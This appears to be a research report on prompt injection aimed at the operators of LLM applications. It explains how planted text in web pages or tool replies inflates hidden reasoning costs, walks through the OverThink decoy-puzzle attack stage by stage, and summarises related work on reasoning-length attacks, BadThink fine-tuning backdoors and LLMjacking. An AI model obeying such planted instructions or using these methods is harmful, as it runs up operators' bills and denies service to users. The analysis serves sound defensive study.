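# Prompt injection that targets the operator of an LLM application: threat models and defences

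## How do LLM applications use outside content, and who pays for the tokens?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built on a large language model (LLM), a program that takes text as input and generates text in reply. The attacker gets text into the model's input that changes what the model does. In the best-known cases, the victim is the user, who receives a false answer or loses private data. Some newer attacks harm the software's operator by raising its costs, tying up its computing capacity or slowing its service, often while the user still gets a correct answer.

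This report refers to three roles. The operator runs the application and pays for its use of the model. The model provider, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, serves the model and bills for its use. The user is the person whose request the application answers. One party can hold two roles. For example, a programmer who runs a coding assistant on a personal account is both user and operator, and OpenAI is both operator and model provider for ChatGPT.

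### One question, one web page

A model's training data end at a cutoff date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives this date as 30 April 2026 for the model of the same name, one of the company's strongest. The training data also leave out most private documents, such as a company's returns policy or a customer's order history. Applications fill these gaps by fetching relevant text when a question comes in and giving both to the model. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation.

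Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether a museum opens on a public holiday. The application turns the question into a search query, and a search engine returns a list of pages. The application downloads one of them, extracts its text, and combines that text with the operator's standing instructions and the user's question to form the model's input. The model provider runs the model on that input, and the application displays the answer. The user sees the question and the answer but not the page's text, which is usually far longer than either.

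That page is external content, meaning text, images, code or tool replies from outside the operator's control that enter the model's input. The museum can edit it, and so can anyone who breaks into the museum's site or can post a comment there. *OVERTHINK* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025), a paper on attacks that lengthen a model's reasoning, also lists code repositories, documents and the emails that an AI assistant reads as channels for such content. It notes that users want the right answer and may have little interest in inspecting its source.

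### Tokens, the context window and hidden reasoning

Models process text in tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words, single characters or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* estimates that a token averages about four characters in English, so 100 tokens make roughly 75 words. Anthropic's *Pricing* puts an average web page at about 2,500 tokens, a large page of technical documentation at about 25,000 and a research paper in PDF at about 125,000.

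A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call, input and output combined. GPT-6 Astra has a window of 1,050,000 tokens, with at most 922,000 for input and 128,000 for output. An average web page takes up about 0.25% of the window. The window therefore does little to limit how much outside content an application can take in, and operators who want a tighter limit have to set one themselves.

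Many current models also generate reasoning tokens, which they use to work through a problem before answering. OpenAI hides this text from users and developers, although developers can request a summary. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a model may generate anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of these tokens, depending on the problem. In the guide's sample usage record, a request with 75 input tokens produced 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024, or about 86 percent, were hidden reasoning.

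An operator has only loose control over that amount. It can choose a level of reasoning effort and set a ceiling on total output, but below the ceiling the length depends on the input, including whatever the application fetched. If the ceiling is too low, the model may reach it while still reasoning, and the operator then pays for the input and the reasoning but receives no answer. OpenAI advises developers who are starting out to leave room for at least 25,000 tokens.

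### Agents and tool replies

The museum question needed one call to the model. An agent is an application that calls the model repeatedly and lets its output trigger actions, such as running a program or searching a database. The model generates a structured request that names a tool and supplies its inputs. The application's code or the provider's servers, not the model, then carry out the request and return the result (a tool reply) to the conversation, as Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes.

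For example, a user might ask a coding agent to repair a failing test. The application sends the model the task and a list of available tools. The model generates a request to open the project's README file, which describes the software. The application opens the file, adds its contents to the conversation and calls the model again. The model then generates a request to run the test, and the application runs it, adds the error message and calls the model again. The loop continues through edits and further test runs until the model generates a final answer instead of a tool request. According to *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, OpenAI's account of its own coding agent, a single turn can include hundreds of tool calls, and the prompt grows with the conversation.

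Two features of this loop affect the bill. First, the number of calls isn't fixed in advance, because each reply influences whether another call follows. Second, the application normally keeps earlier replies in the conversation because later steps may need them, so the provider can charge for the same text on every later call. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) bases its account of attacks on agents on this second feature.

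Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard whose maintainers compare it to a USB-C port, which gives many devices one kind of connector. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) distinguishes hosts, clients and servers. The host is the application, such as a coding agent. Each client runs inside the host and handles the connection to one server. A server is a program that offers tools, and it can run on the user's computer or on the internet under another company's control.

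In an example from Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the client asks a weather tool about New York, and the server returns the temperature and cloud cover in a few words, which the host passes to the model. A reply can also contain images, audio, links or whole files, and the server determines its length unless the host cuts it short. The specification recommends that clients check replies before passing them on and that a person be able to refuse a tool call. It also recommends giving the model a tool's error messages so it can correct its request and try again. Even a harmless reply can therefore lead to another paid call.

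MCP is designed so that a server receives only the information it needs, while the full conversation stays with the host. The July 2026 revision also made each request self-contained, so the protocol keeps no record of a session. Zhang and colleagues point out that this leaves the host to assemble the conversation. The host therefore controls which replies stay in the model's input, and the operator pays for those replies.

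### Why a model can mistake data for instructions

An LLM receives the operator's instructions, the user's question and the fetched page as one sequence of tokens. A conventional program, by contrast, can send a database the command and the data separately, and the database will not execute the data. LLM applications do label the parts of the sequence, but the labels are also tokens. Training teaches a model to give some parts more weight than others, which makes it likely but never certain that the model will treat a web page only as information. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) attributes the vulnerability to the way applications combine developer instructions and third-party data in one natural-language context, with no reliable way to preserve the boundary between them.

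Attackers exploit the weakness in two ways. In direct prompt injection, the attacker uses the application and types the manipulative text into it. In indirect prompt injection, which Greshake and colleagues described in 2023, the attacker puts the text into external content that the application may fetch while serving someone else. Planted content is external content that an attacker has written or altered for this purpose. For example, a sentence on the museum's page, invisible to human readers, might tell any AI system to recommend a different museum.

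Khodayari and colleagues define indirect prompt injection as a model following instructions embedded in the content. Attacks that drive up costs need a slightly wider definition, in which planted text changes how the model behaves. A passage can lead a model to generate thousands of extra tokens without containing anything a reader would recognise as an instruction.

A direct attacker has to send requests, so the operator can slow down or block the account that sends them. An indirect attacker may never contact the application. The expensive requests come from ordinary users asking ordinary questions, and one altered page can affect every application that fetches it.

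### What a request costs

Model providers that sell access to developers meter it by the token, and they charge different rates for different kinds. OpenAI's *Flagship models* listed these standard rates in late November 2026, in US dollars per million tokens:

| Model | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $1.00 | $50.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 |
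| GPT-6.1 Terra | $1.00 | $0.05 | $5.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 |

Input is everything the application sends, including web pages and tool replies. Cached input is text that the provider has recently processed for the same customer and can reuse. Here it costs a tenth or a twentieth of the normal input rate, although storing the text initially costs somewhat more than ordinary input. Output costs five times as much as input for all four models. The ratio is the same for Anthropic's strongest generally available model, which costs $8 for input and $40 for output, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

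Reasoning tokens count as output tokens, the most expensive category. OpenAI bills them at the output rate, and Google labels the output price of its Gemini models as "including thinking tokens".

Suppose the operator uses GPT-6 Astra to answer the museum question, the instructions and question take 500 tokens, the page is of average length, and the output matches OpenAI's sample record. The 3,000 input tokens cost 3 cents. The 1,186 output tokens cost about 5.9 cents, 5.1 for the reasoning and 0.8 for the answer. OpenAI's web search fee adds 1 cent, for a total of about 10 cents. Every further thousand reasoning tokens would add 5 cents, and the user would notice at most a longer wait. The same tokens would cost a hundredth as much with GPT-6 Luna, so the choice of model can affect the bill more than anything on the page.

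For a longer task, Anthropic describes a one-hour coding session with its model Claude Opus 5. The session uses 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens and costs 70.5 cents, including 8 cents for running time. If 40,000 of the input tokens come from the cache, the total falls to 52.5 cents. Output still costs 37.5 cents, so its share of the bill rises from 53 to 71 percent. Caching therefore reduces the cost of resending the same tool replies but does not reduce the cost of extra reasoning.

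### Who bears the extra cost

Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5.2 by the token to developers and also includes it in subscription plans, so if an attack adds a dollar's worth of tokens to a request, who pays for them depends on how the user accesses the model.

The user of a flat-fee chatbot pays a fixed subscription or nothing, however long the reasoning is. Kumar and colleagues stress that this insulates users from token prices and leaves the service to absorb the extra cost. If the service buys its model from another company, it pays that company more. If it runs its own model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, it loses computing time that could have served other customers. However, Yotta Labs (2026), a vendor of AI services, reports that ChatGPT's Pro, Business and Enterprise plans cap the number of weekly or monthly messages to the top model. Under some Enterprise agreements, OpenAI instead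 bills customers for input, cached input and output, so the employer pays the extra cost, not the employee who asked the question.

When a company runs a support bot, the person using it is not the one paying for the tokens. For example, when a shopper asks a retailer's bot about a pair of boots, the bot fetches the product page, which may include reviews written by strangers. The retailer is the operator and pays the model provider for every token. If a correct answer costs the retailer ten times the usual amount, the shopper has no reason to complain, and the retailer may learn of it only from its usage records. Those records include the number of reasoning tokens, but someone has to check them request by request. If the retailer rents its bot from a software firm at a fixed price per conversation, that firm bears the risk, at least until the contract comes up for renewal.

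A developer who runs a coding agent on a metered account is both user and operator, and pays for each extra token personally or through an employer. This arrangement gives the victim the best chance of noticing the extra tokens, because the person who watches the agent work also receives the bill. The agent also reads a lot of outside content, since coding routinely draws on other people's libraries, documentation and repositories. Under a flat subscription, the company that sells the agent pays for the extra tokens instead.

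Some operators avoid token bills by running a model with downloadable weights on their own machines. They pay for hardware and electricity instead, so an attack mainly reduces their capacity to serve requests. Kumar and colleagues note that unusually long generations can lengthen the queue for other requests, so an attack may also delay users whose own questions never touched the planted content.

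## What changes when the attacker's target is the operator?

Security engineers plan defences around a threat model, a description of who might attack a system and how. It covers the asset to protect, the victim, the attacker's goal, the access and knowledge the attacker needs, and the sign that the attack has succeeded.

Kumar and colleagues note that earlier prompt-injection attacks aimed to change a model's output. In a typical data theft, an attacker emails someone whose AI assistant reads incoming mail, and the text leads the assistant to forward private messages to an outside address. In an action hijack, planted text leads an agent to do something the user never requested, such as buying a product or deleting a file. An attack on the operator also begins with text in external content, but the rest of the threat model changes.

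| Part | Data theft or action hijacking | Injection aimed at the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | Private data, or control over what the application does | Money, computing capacity and the ability to answer on time |
| Victim | Usually the user, or the organisation that owns the data | The operator, and sometimes users who wait longer or get no answer |
| Goal | Obtain information or cause a particular action | Cause extra work or prevent an answer |
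| Access | A place to plant text, plus a route out for the data or a tool that can carry out the action | A place to plant text |
| Knowledge | Which data and tools the application can reach | Which requests will fetch the text, and what makes similar models work longer |
| Sign of success | The data arrive or the action happens | Higher token counts, slower service or missing answers |

An attacker who targets the operator has difficulty telling whether the attack worked. A data thief can look at the stolen data, but usage records stay with the operator. In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang and colleagues consider an attacker who controls the replies of a remote service the operator has already approved. This attacker sees the requests that reach the service but not the full conversation, the operator's files or the bill, and so has to test the injected text elsewhere and hope it works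 the same way on the target. Kumar and colleagues allow for this by assuming that the attacker can query either the target model or a substitute.

### No stolen data and no forbidden action

An operator can often stop data theft by blocking the ways data can leave the application. For example, it can require the user's approval before an email assistant writes to a new address. That rule does not stop a web page from making the model generate 20,000 reasoning tokens, because reasoning is part of the service the operator pays for. The attack needs no private data, and the application takes only steps it also takes in normal use.

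Zhang and colleagues similarly point out that a list of approved tools keeps unknown services out but does not limit how much processing an approved service's later replies can cause. A reply can match its declared format, suit the task and comply with content policy, and still add to the bill. Formal accounts of prompt injection usually describe an attacker who redirects the model to a different task. But denial of wallet, which harms the victim by running up metered charges, can succeed while the model continues with the user's task.

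### Ordinary users send the expensive requests

Suppose a retailer's support bot accepts up to 20 questions an hour from each shopper. An attacker posts a review of a pair of boots that adds 20,000 reasoning tokens to any answer that draws on it. Over a weekend, 500 shoppers each ask one question about the boots. At GPT-6 Astra's output rate, the extra tokens cost the retailer a dollar per question, or $500 in total. No shopper comes near the limit, and they all receive correct answers.

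The limit does not help, because the retailer's own customers sent the requests. But if the retailer grouped its token use by source page, it would find that all 500 expensive requests had fetched the same product page.

The attacker gives up some control in exchange for this cover. The retailer's traffic determines how many requests the review affects and when, and a review of an unpopular boot may never reach the model. Kumar and colleagues therefore define the attacker's goal in terms of questions that depend on the altered source.

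### Money, capacity, delay and lost answers

An operator that pays by the token loses money. The service keeps working, and the loss appears on the next invoice.

An operator that runs its own model mainly loses capacity. In the available measurements, attackers sent their own prompts, but the load on the hardware depends on the length of the generation, not on who caused it. *ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) ran a model on a private server with 16 processors and sent it a few prompts a minute, optimised to produce very long outputs. In the worst case, throughput fell to 1 percent of its normal level. *ReasoningBomb* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated a service in which 10 percent of the traffic was malicious. The malicious requests took 64.3 percent of the computing time and roughly halved the throughput of legitimate requests, even with a limit of about 32,000 tokens per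 response. Neither experiment shows what would happen to a large commercial service, which can spread the load over far more machines.

Long reasoning can also exhaust capacity without an attacker. In their survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite the launch of DeepSeek-R1 as an example. The available capacity ran out, disrupting the service, because traffic was heavy and the computing power needed for the model's reasoning had been underestimated.

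Delays affect the user whose question fetched the planted content and anyone else in the queue. In the ThinkTrap test, response latency rose up to 100-fold.

Finally, users may get no answer, because a ceiling or budget stops the work early or because the hardware fails under the load. According to slides that Li and colleagues presented in February 2026, memory use on their server doubled in one test, and some processes eventually crashed.

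Limits that protect an operator from high bills can also let an attacker deny service to users. Kelly, Glavin and Barrett (2021), in *Denial of Wallet*, observed this in cloud software, where an attacker can cause an outage by using up the allowance set by timeouts and request limits. In the museum question, planted text that adds 20,000 reasoning tokens raises the cost with GPT-6 Astra from about 10 cents to $1.10, but the user still gets an answer. If the operator sets a ceiling of 5,000 output tokens, the model stops while still reasoning, so the operator pays 29 cents and the user gets nothing.

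Agents face the same trade-off over a whole task. A session budget (a limit on tokens, steps, time or money for one task) limits how far the cost can grow, but *Persistent Billable State* points out that the attack can use up the budget before the agent finishes its work.

### When the answer has to stay correct

An attacker who wants to drain money over weeks needs the answers to stay correct, because users may report a wrong answer and an engineer who investigates may find the planted text. Kumar and colleagues' attack therefore lengthens the hidden reasoning, and they require the visible answer to stay close to the original and contain no trace of the manipulation.

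Other attackers don't need the answer to be correct. Someone who wants to stop a service from answering fails if any answer arrives. Someone who sends expensive prompts from their own account is the only one who reads the replies, so nobody else will complain if they are wrong. Kumar and colleagues list accuracy as a feature of their attack that ThinkTrap and ReasoningBomb lack, but those two attacks don't need it.

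Attacks on agents are a mixed case. Zhang and colleagues do not assume that the user's task still succeeds under their attack. Agents fail at long tasks for ordinary reasons, so one failed session may not raise suspicion, but repeated failures involving the same tool probably would.

The survey of resource-consumption threats draws a related distinction between two kinds of model output. "Overthinking" is output that stays relevant to the task and ends normally but is longer than necessary. "Unbounded drift" is output that no longer follows the task or doesn't stop when it should, for example because the model repeats itself in a loop. An attacker who needs to preserve the answer will aim for overthinking. Drift can use more tokens per request, but it is more likely to hit a limit and leave the user without an answer. A generation can also begin as overthinking and turn into drift.

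### From hash tables to token bills

These attacks rely on inputs that are easy to supply but take a lot of computation to process, an idea much older than LLMs. *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks* (Crosby and Wallach, 2003) described a general class of such attacks. Its main example was the hash table, which programs use to look up stored items quickly. A formula assigns each item to one of many buckets, and lookups are fast as long as the items spread out evenly. An attacker who knows the formula can choose items that all land in the same bucket, so the program has to search a growing list each time it adds one. The total work for *n* items then grows in proportion to *n*² instead of *n*.

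Crosby and Wallach loaded around 100,000 such strings into the programming language Perl. Perl took almost two hours, compared with two seconds for a similar set that did not collide. They also attacked Bro, a network intrusion detector, using less bandwidth than a dial-up modem. After six minutes, Bro was dropping up to 71 percent of the traffic it was supposed to inspect.

The same paper mentions an even closer precursor to planted content. Simson Garfinkel had described web pages whose nested tables made browsers do excessive work to calculate the layout. The victim's own browser fetched the page, so the attacker did not have to send the victim anything.

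Programmers could largely fix the hash-table problem by using hash functions whose collisions an attacker cannot predict. They could also limit the work per lookup. One program that Crosby and Wallach examined stopped after checking 100 items in a bucket and treated the item it was looking for as missing. Operators of reasoning models can set a similar limit, but it is harder to see how they could find an equivalent of the unpredictable hash function. Some questions need long reasoning, and an operator that rules it out will lose those answers.

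Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks in *Sponge Examples* (2020). Research on machine learning security had concentrated on secrecy and correct outputs and largely overlooked availability, meaning whether a system responds in time. They searched for inputs of normal length that used as much energy or time as possible. For language models, one method was to find text that splits into many tokens. In their example, one typo in the rare word "athazagoraphobia" increases it from four tokens to seven without changing the number of letters.

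*Sponge Examples: Energy-Latency Attacks on Neural Networks* describes inputs that often increased the energy use and latency of language models by a factor of 30. One 50-character input raised the response time of Microsoft's Azure translation service from one millisecond to six seconds. The paper also considers a "blind" attacker, who knows nothing about the target, cannot measure it and has to reuse inputs that worked on other models. Someone who plants text on a web page is often in nearly the same position.

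The financial version of the attack came from cloud billing. In serverless computing, a developer uploads a short program, and a cloud company runs it on request and charges for the running time. When traffic surges, the platform starts more copies, so a flood of requests that would have overwhelmed a single server produces a large bill instead. Kelly and colleagues defined denial of wallet as the deliberate, mass and continual triggering of such programs to exhaust the owner's finances.

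Kelly and colleagues calculated that 1,000 machines, each sending 2,000 requests an hour, would cost the owner about $40,000 in a month. Traffic spread across many machines could stay under ordinary rate limits and look like growing popularity. They knew of no recorded attack at the time, so they guessed at the motives. In their main example, a company secretly inflates the traffic of a competing start-up. The start-up pays the higher bills, perhaps borrows money to expand, and then finds that its apparent customers have vanished. A small literature on the subject has since developed, and *A Comprehensive Review of Denial of Wallet Attacks in Serverless Architectures* (2025) screened 30 records on it.

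Kelly and colleagues also showed how an attacker can raise the cost of each request. In their test, a program that shrinks uploaded pictures to thumbnails took about 0.24 seconds for a picture 540 pixels wide and 9.9 seconds for one 8,640 pixels wide, roughly 41 times as long. Planted content also raises the cost per request, but the serverless attacker still has to send the requests, either directly or through a network of hijacked machines.

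### Other attacks that lead to similar bills

The survey by Zhang and colleagues covers attacks that raise computing costs by causing extended or uncontrolled generation. It does not cover ordinary efficiency work or every kind of denial of service outside text generation. It sorts attacks by the output they produce, so web pages with planted text appear next to poisoned training data. Sorting them by how the attacker got in would be more useful to an operator, because each route calls for a different response.

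In ThinkTrap and ReasoningBomb, the attacker is a customer of the service. To find an effective prompt, Li and colleagues turn a short list of numbers into text, send the text to the service, measure the length of the reply and adjust the numbers. This search typically costs between 10 and 50 cents. The attacker then submits fewer than ten of the finished prompts a minute, which stays within the kind of limit that commercial services commonly enforce.

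Liu and colleagues instead assume an attacker with flat-fee subscriptions, possibly several at once to get around per-account limits. They trained one model to write short, natural-looking puzzles that make other models reason at length. Waiting for the full response to every puzzle would have slowed the search as the puzzles improved, so they used a small predictor to estimate the response length in advance. The resulting prompts produced six to seven times as many tokens as ordinary queries did. The paper also reports an average amplification of 286.7, but that figure is the ratio of generated tokens to prompt tokens, so it mostly reflects how short the prompts were.

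Short prompts matter to these attackers, and Liu and colleagues criticise attacks that depend on long inserted text. Their objection is weaker for planted content, because the attacker writes the page once and the operator pays to process it each time. A service can suspend an abusive customer, limit each account's total tokens or charge by the token, but these measures don't affect someone who has only edited a web page.

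Attackers can also interfere with the model before anyone uses it. Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022) moved the sponge attack into training in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, where an attacker who controls a few updates can make the finished model slower on every input. In *BadThink*, Liu, Li and colleagues altered the data for fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a model to a purpose. The resulting models behaved normally unless a prompt contained a trigger, an oddly worded request to check the work. When the trigger was present, the models reasoned more than 17 times as long on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, with little effect on accuracy.

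*BadThink* presents this as an improvement on planted decoy problems, which it calls brittle and easy to neutralise. The effect does persist in the model, whereas an operator can stop fetching a malicious page. But the attacker needs access to the training data, and in the experiments between 10 and 40 percent of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned. The main defence is to check the training data and the companies that supply or process it.

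The most visible losses come from "LLMjacking", a term the security company Sysdig coined for the illicit use of a model, most often through stolen credentials. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) describes thieves who used victims' accounts themselves or sold access to banned users and people in sanctioned countries. Role-play made up about 95 percent of the prompts Sysdig examined. On one day in July 2024, the company recorded 61,000 requests within three hours.

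Google Cloud's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) reports fraudulent bills of hundreds of thousands of dollars. David's *LLMjacking* (2026), which summarises Google's findings, reports that some victims' losses reached $1 million before anyone cut off the thieves' access.

LLMjackers steal keys to get the model's output, and the victim's bill is a side effect. Attackers who plant text to raise costs usually gain nothing from the extra tokens except the damage. An operator whose spending suddenly rises should check where the requests came from to tell the two attacks apart. Revoking the stolen key ends the theft if the requests came from unfamiliar machines, but a new key won't help if they came from the operator's own application, because the application will fetch the page with the planted text again.

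Some attacks combine features of both. The survey describes LeechHijack, in which an attacker adds their own work to an agent's reasoning while the agent's output still looks normal. The attacker gets computation without stealing a key, and the operator pays for it.

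## How can planted text make a model reason longer without changing its answer?

OverThink is an attack that Kumar and colleagues first described in February 2025 and revised in 2026. The attacker hides a puzzle in a web page. When an application fetches the page to answer a user's question, the model works through the puzzle in its hidden reasoning before answering.

Researchers call this a slowdown attack, one that makes a model do more work per request. The planted puzzle is a decoy problem, a harmless-looking task meant only to make the model reason at length.

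### The attacker's objective

Let *q* be the user's question, *z* the original page and *z*′ the page after the attacker has altered it. *R*(*q*, *z*) is the number of reasoning tokens the model generates, and *A*(*q*, *z*) is its visible answer. *G*(*z*) is the verdict of a guardrail, a separate classifier or model that screens inputs or outputs. The attacker looks for the *z*′ that will

maximise E[*R*(*q*, *z*′)], subject to *A*(*q*, *z*′) ≈ *A*(*q*, *z*) and *G*(*z*′) = *G*(*z*).

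E is the expected value, the average over many runs. The objective needs an average because the same model can reason for different lengths on the same input. The first condition requires the answer to stay about the same and show no trace of the puzzle. The second requires the guardrail to treat the altered page as it treated the original.

The usual automated attacks on language models adjust a prompt step by step until the model produces a particular string, such as the opening words of a forbidden answer. They don't fit this objective because an attacker who wants longer reasoning has no particular string to target. The attacker could suppress the token that ends a generation, but Kumar and colleagues point out that this tends to produce long, incoherent text, which breaks the first condition. They start instead from a problem that already takes a model a long time to solve.

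### Why a Sudoku costs more than an olympiad problem

The first of OverThink's four stages is to choose the type of problem. The researchers gave six types to three reasoning models (OpenAI's o1 and o1-mini, and DeepSeek-R1) and counted the reasoning tokens:

| Problem | Average reasoning tokens |
|---|---|
| Sudoku | 21,080 |
| Markov decision process | 14,932 |
| ARC (visual pattern puzzles) | 11,200 |
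| International Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 8,923 |
| SimpleBench (everyday trick questions) | 2,030 |
| Quantum physics | 1,464 |

Both o1 and DeepSeek-R1 used more tokens on Sudoku than on maths olympiad problems, but the gap was larger for o1. It used 20,588 tokens on Sudoku and 6,259 on the olympiad problems, while DeepSeek-R1 used 17,092 and 12,595.

Kumar and colleagues suggest that checking causes the extra reasoning. A Sudoku solver can test every digit against its row, column and box, and goes back to an earlier step when digits clash. Reasoning models do the same in text, and each return uses more tokens. In an olympiad problem, it is much harder to tell whether a half-finished idea is wrong, so the model has less to go back and correct.

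Solving a Markov decision process, like solving a Sudoku, takes many small steps that the model can check. The process describes a set of situations, the choices available in each, and the odds of where each choice leads. To solve it, the model has to estimate the long-run value of every situation through many rounds of small sums.

The explanation is a hypothesis. The token counts don't settle it, because a Sudoku needs many steps even when the solver makes no mistakes. Either way, an operator can't judge how expensive a passage will be by how difficult it looks to a person.

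### Tuning the puzzle and writing the instructions

Puzzles of the same type can take very different numbers of reasoning tokens to solve, so the second stage searches for ones that take many. A language model receives a few earlier puzzles with their scores and writes new variants. The attacker tries each variant on the target model, counts the reasoning tokens and keeps the variants that score well as examples for the next round. The search stops when a puzzle reaches the desired score or the rounds run out. The paper compares the task to choosing among slot machines with a limited number of pulls, since every trial costs money and the same puzzle produces a different number of tokens each time.

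In the third stage, the attacker writes instructions that must get the model to solve the puzzle but keep the solution out of its visible answer. Kumar and colleagues compared three versions on a murder mystery. With the first, the model wrote in its reasoning that the request was inappropriate and answered from the story alone. The second required so much calculation that the model skipped most of it and assumed a result. With the third, the model wrote in its reasoning that the prompt was strange but then worked through the whole puzzle.

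An experiment with o1 on five questions tested these two stages separately and together. Hand-written planted text with its instructions multiplied the reasoning tokens by 9.7, the search without that text multiplied them by 1.47, and the combination multiplied them by 18.1. A puzzle that requires long reasoning therefore adds few tokens by comparison unless something on the page also gets the model to solve it.

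### Planting a general or a tailored passage

In the last stage, the attacker places the passage in a source. Context-agnostic planting uses one general passage that can be pasted into a page on any subject. Context-aware planting rewrites the puzzle to suit the page. In an article about Mars, for example, the puzzle might appear as a calculation in a landing simulation.

In one test, the question was what year the first human landed on Mars, and the model had a Wikipedia article to work from. It used 384 reasoning tokens with the original article, 5,888 with the tailored passage and 10,624 with the general one. In all three cases, it answered correctly that nobody has landed there.

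The five-question test on o1 shows the same trade-off. The baseline was 751 reasoning tokens:

| Planted passage | Reasoning tokens | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored, hand-written | 1,711 | 2.3× |
| General, hand-written | 7,313 | 9.7× |
| Tailored, after the search | 5,850 | 7.8× |
| General, after the search | 13,555 | 18.1× |

The general passage costs the operator more, and the attacker can reuse it on thousands of pages. But an editor or a filter can more easily notice a puzzle in the middle of an unrelated article. Kumar and colleagues argue that human readers would take it for ordinary internet clutter, such as spam written for search engines. They also concede that the attack is much easier to notice in the input than in the output.

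All five answers stayed correct in each of these tests, but their text changed. With the hand-written tailored passage, the average visible answer shrank from 102 tokens to 37.

### Results on nine models

In the larger test, Kumar and colleagues used the general passage on nine models and three sets of questions. FreshQA contains factual questions, some with false premises, and the researchers supplied the linked Wikipedia articles, which run to thousands of tokens. SQuAD's passages also come from Wikipedia but average only about 118 tokens. MuSR consists of stories of about 900 tokens that require deduction, such as working out who committed a murder, where a character would look for an object or how to divide people into teams.

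The table gives the number of reasoning tokens without and with the planted passage. The amplification factor, in brackets, is resource use under attack divided by baseline use. The baseline here is the same model answering the same questions from unaltered text.

| Model | FreshQA | SQuAD | MuSR murder mysteries |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 570 → 7,150 (13×) | 160 → 7,440 (46×) | 1,300 → 7,710 (6×) |
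| DeepSeek-R1 | 550 → 3,190 (6×) | 220 → 4,450 (20×) | 380 → 710 (2×) |
| o3-mini | 560 → 2,180 (4×) | 140 → 4,900 (35×) | 650 → 4,920 (8×) |
| o4-mini | 100 → 3,680 (9×) | 390 → 3,310 (36×) | 390 → 3,710 (10×) |
| GPT-5 | 560 → 3,610 (6×) | 150 → 2,940 (20×) | 1,030 → 5,770 (6×) |
| Gemini 2.5 | 450 → 5,820 (13×) | 160 → 6,120 (39×) | 1,180 → 5,680 (5×) |
| Claude 3.7 | 340 → 1,710 (5×) | 140 → 2,870 (20×) | 670 → 1,810 (3×) |
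| Grok | 960 → 10,590 (11×) | 430 → 11,730 (27×) | 970 → 10,900 (11×) |
| Mistral | 1,050 → 3,600 (3×) | 260 → 3,490 (13×) | 800 → 3,980 (5×) |

The o4-mini row contains an error. Its multiples roughly fit the token counts only if the FreshQA and SQuAD baselines (100 and 390) are swapped.

The most quoted result is the 46-fold increase in o1's reasoning tokens on SQuAD. The multiple is so large because SQuAD questions are easy, and o1 normally uses only 160 reasoning tokens on them. The planted passage added between about 6,400 and 7,300 tokens on every set of questions, because the puzzle was the same each time. On the murder mysteries, a similar number of extra tokens was a 6-fold increase.

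Comparing models by multiples can also be misleading, because a model with a smaller multiple can generate more extra tokens. Grok's 27-fold increase on SQuAD was smaller than o1's, but Grok generated about 11,300 extra tokens and o1 about 7,300. Grok's input also grew more than the other models' inputs. On the murder mysteries, it grew by almost 4,700 tokens, compared with about 340 for o1, so Grok's planted text may have been longer.

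For o1, about 340 tokens of planted text led to around 7,000 tokens of reasoning. The researchers used the hand-written passage throughout the nine-model test instead of the strongest version of the attack, because running the search for every model and set of questions would have cost too much.

DeepSeek-R1 reacted least on MuSR, where its reasoning on the team-allocation stories rose only from 440 to 600 tokens. The same approach had increased its reasoning twentyfold on SQuAD. Susceptibility therefore depends on the task as well as the model, so an operator can't infer how susceptible a model is on one task from a test on another.

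### Did the answers stay correct?

Another language model compared each answer with a list of known facts, and the researchers then reviewed the results by hand. On FreshQA, no model's accuracy changed by more than five percentage points. o1 rose from 91 to 95 percent, and GPT-5 fell from 84 to 80. On SQuAD, accuracy changed by at most one point for every model except Grok, which fell from 100 to 90 percent.

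Accuracy fell more on the murder mysteries. It dropped for eight of the nine models, by 2 to 14 points, with the largest drop for Claude 3.7, from 80 to 66 percent. Some of this may be chance, since accuracy on the other two kinds of story sometimes rose and sometimes fell. But a drop is plausible, because the puzzle has more chances to interfere when a question already needs long reasoning.

The researchers also scored each answer on whether it contained anything about the puzzle. An answer with nothing about the puzzle got full marks, one partly about it got half, and one only about it got zero. The average score was 93 percent or higher for every model and set of questions, and usually 100.

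Their demonstration on ChatGPT shows what this score can miss. They uploaded an article about Mars landings and asked who was the first person to land there. ChatGPT took 11 seconds to answer with the original document and 93 seconds, 8.4 times as long, with the altered one. Both times it correctly answered that nobody had. But the second answer also contained the phrase "in a fun twist, true", a leftover from the planted instructions. Most users would probably ignore it, but an engineer who saw the same odd wording in many answers would have a clue that someone had tampered with the input.

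### Attacking a model without testing on it

Kumar and colleagues tuned passages on one model and tried them on others, again with five questions, to test how well an attacker can do with a substitute model.

A passage tuned on o1 increased DeepSeek-R1's reasoning 12-fold, slightly more than the 10.5-fold increase from a passage tuned on DeepSeek-R1 itself. The DeepSeek-R1 passage increased o1's reasoning 11.4-fold. Passages tuned on o1-mini transferred less well, increasing reasoning 7.5-fold on DeepSeek-R1 and only 2.9-fold on o1.

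DeepSeek-R1 has downloadable weights, so an attacker can tune a passage on private hardware without sending OpenAI any suspicious requests. But the three models date from about the same time, and five questions are too few to show how well a passage would work on a model released a year later.

Choosing a lower reasoning effort gave the operator only partial protection. The planted passage raised o1's reasoning from 345 to 4,940 tokens at the low setting and from 806 to 10,176 at the high setting. Low effort about halved the number of added tokens, but reasoning grew by a larger factor, 14.3 compared with 12.6, because the setting reduced normal reasoning even more.

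### Images and coding agents

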